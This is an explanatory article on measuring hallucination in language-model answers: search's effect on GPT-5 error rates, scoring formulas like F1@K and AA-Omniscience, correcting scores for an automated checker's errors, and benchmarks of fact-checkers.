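Many chatbots can now search the web before or while they write. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates with browsing off and on, in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The table shows the rates for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. LongFact tests long answers about concepts or particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore tests biographies.

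| Test | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search helped most with the biographies, which depend heavily on names and dates, but biographies are an easy test. GPT-5.2 had a far higher failure rate on HalluHard's harder questions, even with search, although HalluHard also counts a true claim as a failure if it cites the wrong source.

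Real conversations also produced more errors than OpenAI's benchmarks. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives results on ChatGPT traffic with search on:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
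| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. All four models could search, so access to search can't explain why the newer two made fewer errors, although they may have used search better.

Later figures are harder to interpret. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. A fall from 20% to 9.5% and a fall from 2% to 0.95% are both 52.5% reductions, so the figure doesn't show how many errors remain. It also doesn't show how much search contributed.

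gpt-5-thinking averages 7.2 correct claims per response with an error rate of 4.5%, or about one incorrect claim in every three responses. A revision step that fixed all of these errors but made 5% of the correct claims wrong would leave about as many errors as before. With a model this accurate, it is safer to revise only claims that the evidence directly contradicts, change as few words as possible and keep the original sentence beside the correction so that readers can compare them.

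## Scoring whole answers and measuring the checker's errors

After a checker has judged every claim in an answer, a program can combine the verdicts into one score for comparing answers or models. Different scoring formulas can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. The checker's mistakes also distort every score built on its verdicts.

### Factual precision

If the evidence supports S of an answer's n checkable claims, its factual precision is

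P = S / n

P is 0.8 for the Curie answer. Min and colleagues introduced this measure with FActScore, and they average P over many answers to score a model.

These scores count every claim equally, though claims often differ in importance. The false claim about Curie's election would mislead a reader more than a birth year that was off by one, but either would lower the score by 0.2. The score also depends on how finely the splitter divides the text.

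Precision ignores how much an answer covers. A reply that said only that Curie was born in Warsaw would score a perfect 1.

### F1@K

*Long-form factuality in large language models*, the 2024 paper that introduced SAFE, proposed a score that also depends on coverage. It sets a number K of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. Recall is then

R = min(S/K, 1)

and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

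F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If no claim is supported, the score is 0. The table applies the formula to two invented answers with K = 64.

| | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Long answer | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The long answer scores more than four times as high, although it contains twelve unsupported claims and the short one contains none.

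When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(n + K), and an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. This threshold is about 39% for the long answer and about 9% for the short one. A model trained to maximise F1@K could therefore gain by adding claims that are more likely to be false than true.

Once S reaches K, only precision matters. The short answer would win if K were 7 or less, so the choice of K can reverse the ranking. For each kind of text, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. K was 11 for prompts that ChatGPT users shared and 32 for LongFact. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses GPT-5 as the checker, takes the median number of supported claims instead. Under either rule, adding a wordier model to the comparison can change another model's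 score.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours longer answers, and they attribute the low score of one version of GPT-3.5 to its shorter answers. That version wrote about nine sentences per answer and averaged 43.5 out of 100, while an older version wrote 16 and averaged 56.0.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and instead reports precision and the number of supported claims separately, along with a check that the answer is helpful. Answers are harder to rank by two numbers than by one, but a reader learns much more from "6 of 6" and "48 of 60" than from 0.17 and 0.77.

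Which answer is better depends on what the reader will do with it. A patient who will act on an answer about a drug without checking it should want high precision and few unsupported claims. A researcher who is collecting leads to verify may prefer the long answer. We can make the preference explicit by counting each supported claim as 1 and subtracting a penalty w for each unsupported one. The short answer then scores 6 and the long one 48 − 12w, so the long answer is better only if w is below 3.5.

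None of these scores measures whether an answer includes the most important facts. K counts claims regardless of subject, so an answer to a question about Curie could reach full recall with 64 true claims about Warsaw.

### Unsettled claims and refusals

A claim that the evidence doesn't settle can count as a failure or be left out of the calculation, and the choice can change the score a lot. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using search results. The labels were 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Precision is 55% if the inconclusive claims count as failures, as they do in VeriScore, and 95% if they are left out. The true figure could be anywhere from 55% to 97%, depending on how many of the inconclusive claims are true.

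Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed systematic review. For others, the search results didn't mention part of the claim. It is safest to publish all three counts, because readers could take a precision of 55% alone to mean that almost half the claims are false, when people found evidence against fewer than 3%.

FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, so a model can improve its score by declining difficult questions. The table compares this method with counting each refusal as zero.

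| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| FActScore, refusals left out | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Refusals counted as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |

FActScore counts irrelevant facts against a model. Excluding them would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%, because the system often copied irrelevant material from its search results.

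F1@K scores a refusal as 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. This is a poor rule for medical or legal questions, where "I don't know" does much less harm than a confident mistake.

### Why longer answers are less precise

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for texts of 100 to 500 words about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. As the texts got longer, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% for the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% for the other subjects.

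If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has almost five times as many true claims as a 100-word one, but nearly nine times as many false ones. F1@K would still usually favour the longer text, at least until the text reached K supported claims.

They tested three explanations on the biographies:

- **Errors lead to more errors.** A false claim made the next one slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect then disappeared. They also planted mistakes in the first sentence and had GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the text was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the planted mistakes.
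- **A long text is harder to continue accurately.** They had GPT-4o write a 200-word section on the person's career after a section on early life. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words barely changed the precision of the second, which went from 92.5% to 92.3%.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split between two parts. Splitting the text raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

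Zhao and colleagues conclude that the third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, is the main cause. For example, GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru included a false date for his promotion to chief justice. The evidence fits this explanation but is indirect, because they couldn't see what GPT-4o knew. They also tested no other model. A user who wants fewer errors can ask for a shorter answer, or for several topics instead of more detail on one.

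To score the texts, they built an evaluator called BAFE, which first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to make sense on its own and runs one Google search. Three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies, and the table shows how often each method's verdict matched the majority label.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
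|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore wrongly rejected facts that were missing from the one page it consulted. For instance, the Wikipedia page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't give the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's own page does. SAFE made five searches per claim and still did worse than BAFE. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to duplicate results and snippets without enough context.

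The test suited BAFE because its subjects had Wikipedia pages, which makes them the easiest people to check with a method that starts with Wikipedia. BAFE's second stage rechecks only the claims that fail the first, so it can correct the rejection of a true claim but not the acceptance of a false one.

### AA-Omniscience

A score can also penalise wrong answers more than refusals. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, did this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't use search or other tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the numbers of each are c, p, i and a, the score is

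100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, and a refusal scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. On an ordinary test that counts only correct answers, any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%. But of the questions it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to 81%, which works out to a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36.

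Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's page for the current version, shows much better results. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The gap between those figures means about 12% of its answers were wrong. The rise in scores since 2025 probably understates the improvement, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

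The page also ranks models by hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, 4%. Fable's is more than half, because it missed 21% of all questions and gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. The hallucination rate is not very informative by itself, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0.

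AA-Omniscience uses short questions with known answers, such as a date, a name or a number, so the grader only has to compare two short texts. A long answer to an open question has no reference answer to compare against. The benchmark's results show what a model can recall and how often it guesses, but not how many claims in a page of its prose are true.

### Correcting a score for the checker's errors

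A checker is a measuring instrument, and its errors can shift a score by a predictable amount. Suppose it accepts a share t of true claims and a share f of false ones. A perfect checker would have t = 1 and f = 0. If x is the share of claims that are actually true, the share the checker accepts is

observed = t·x + f·(1 − x) = f + (t − f)·x

Subtracting f and dividing by t − f gives the true share:

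x = (observed − f) / (t − f)

If the checker accepts 90% of true claims (t = 0.90) and 10% of false ones (f = 0.10), an observed score of 0.85 gives a corrected score of 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94. The raw score therefore understates the text's accuracy. For example, suppose 1,500 of 1,600 claims are true. The checker accepts 1,350 of the true claims and 10 of the 100 false ones, for a total of 1,360, or 85%.

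The correction doesn't show which claims are true. In this example, 150 of the 240 claims the checker rejects are true, but fewer than 1% of the claims it accepts are false.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. Lee and colleagues also show that the raw score is too low when the true share is above f/(f + 1 − t) and too high when it is below. With the rates above, this threshold is 0.5. With f = 0.30 it is 0.75, so a lenient checker gives texts with many errors too high a score.

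An imperfect checker also shrinks the measured difference between models. With t = 0.90 and f = 0.10, models with true shares of 0.95 and 0.90 would have raw scores of 0.86 and 0.82. The correction recovers the true difference if both error rates are the same for both models.

### Measuring t and f

To estimate t and f, people label a sample of claims as true or false, and the checker judges the same claims. The estimate of t is the checker's acceptance rate on claims labelled true, and the estimate of f is its acceptance rate on claims labelled false. The sample can have a different mix of true and false claims from the text being scored, because the two rates are measured separately.

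The claims must still be of the same kind, because a checker that works well on birthplaces may be less accurate on drug interactions. Suppose a checker has t = 0.95 on biographies but only 0.80 on medical claims, with f = 0.10 on both, and accepts 76% of the claims in a set of medical answers. The corrected score is 0.94 with the medical rates, but would be 0.78 with the biography rates.

The checker's error rate can also depend on which model wrote the claims. GPT-4o and GLM-4 made more mistakes on their own news stories than on each other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one measurement of a judge's error rates can be used for several models only if those rates are the same for each model.

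It also describes PPI++, which uses human labels on answers from the model under test. PPI++ starts with the share of the labelled sample that people found true, then adds the checker's acceptance rate on the full set minus its rate on the sample. If people find 92% of the sample true, and the checker accepts 84% of the sample and 85% of the full set, the simplest version estimates that 93% of the full set is true. The full method scales the adjustment to reduce random error.

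Sampling error enters in three places: the set of claims being scored, the estimate of t and the estimate of f. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected score. In the notation used here, with N claims scored, m₁ human-labelled true claims and m₀ false ones, it is

[observed·(1 − observed)/N + x²·t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − x)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)²

For the example with a score of 0.94, suppose N is 1,000 and people have labelled 100 true and 100 false claims. The 95% margin of error is then about ±0.07. Running the checker on 10,000 claims instead of 1,000 would hardly reduce this margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from t. The corrected score would be 0.88 if t were 0.95, and 1.00 if t were 0.85. Changing f from 0.10 to 0.20 would lower the score by only about 0.01.

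When most of the text is true, it is therefore better to use most of the human labels on true claims. Labelling 180 true claims and 20 false ones would cut the margin to about ±0.06. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample of about ten claims of each type, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

The raw score of 0.85 would have a margin of only ±0.02, but the true value is far outside that range. Even the larger margin may be too small, because the formula treats claims as independent, while claims from one answer often share a subject and the same search results.

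The correction can also produce impossible results. If the checker accepted all five claims in the Curie answer, the formula would put the share of true claims at 1.125. The corrected score exceeds 1 whenever the share of claims the checker accepts is above t, and falls below 0 whenever that share is below f. This can easily happen by chance in a single short answer.

Corrected scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 in large tests. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of language models as judges, 30 of 35 corrected scores were above 1. For 28 of them, the whole confidence interval was above 1, which random error is unlikely to explain. The judges' error rates had probably changed between the calibration data and the test. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human-labelled negative examples for one film catalogue, and three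 of the four corrected scores for that catalogue were below 0.

### What benchmarks of checkers found

In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) measured the error rates of several checkers on ChatGPT's answers. They chose 94 answers likely to contain errors and split them into 678 claims, 661 of them worth checking. Ten annotators, from master's students to professors, worked in pairs and discussed their disagreements. Labelling one answer took 15 to 30 minutes even with a tool that collected evidence.

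They found 159 false claims and couldn't settle another 30 even after searching by hand. The automatically collected evidence wasn't enough for them to decide a third of the claims. The table gives each checker's t and f, with f calculated from the share of false claims it caught.

| Checker | Evidence | t | f | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
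| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | Web | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | Web | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Perplexity.ai | Web | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | Web | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Even the GPT-4 checker would give a raw score of only 66% to a text in which 90% of the claims were true. Checkers built on current models should do better, but their developers still need to measure both rates.

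The paper's main result is that the best checker, the GPT-4 one, had an F1 score of only 0.63 for finding false claims, ahead of Perplexity.ai at 0.53. But the published precision and recall imply that about 28% of the claims counted as false in GPT-4's test and only 19% in the other tests, perhaps because GPT-4's test counted the unsettled claims as false. With 19% false claims, the same t and f would give GPT-4 an F1 of about 0.53, no better than Perplexity.ai. F1 depends on how common false claims are, so t and f are a better basis for comparing checkers.

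Human labels have errors too. Seo and colleagues found wrong or ambiguous labels in about 16% of their 1,749 examples. They examined 344 cases where a model's well-argued verdict differed from the original label, and the model was wrong in only 68 of them. The researchers who rechecked these cases initially agreed with each other only 52.4% of the time.

The ambiguous cases mostly involved missing context or wording with more than one reading. Some depended on rounding, such as whether "1000" matches "1000.3". o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on only 69% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 85% of the clear ones. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples first.

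Wrong labels distort the correction. Suppose a checker's actual rates are t = 0.90 and f = 0.10, but one in ten of the claims that people labelled false is actually true. The measured f would be 0.18. This would barely change the estimate for a text in which 94% of the claims are true, but if half the claims were true, the estimate would be 0.44 instead of 0.50.

Belikova and Rykov argue in *Mycelium*, their October 2026 review of detection benchmarks, that a checker's score depends partly on the benchmark. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence. In the Curie answer, one annotator might mark only "elected" as false and another the whole sentence. A checker that marked only "elected" would match the first annotator perfectly but the second hardly at all, even though it had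 found the error.

Some benchmarks collect mistakes that models make in ordinary use, while others plant false details or choose questions likely to cause mistakes. Belikova and Rykov warn that results on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of true claims, 40% of natural errors and 5% of planted errors. If half the claims in a set of ordinary answers were true, the raw score would be 0.65. Correcting it with the rate for planted errors would give 0.71, which is even further from the true value of 0.5.
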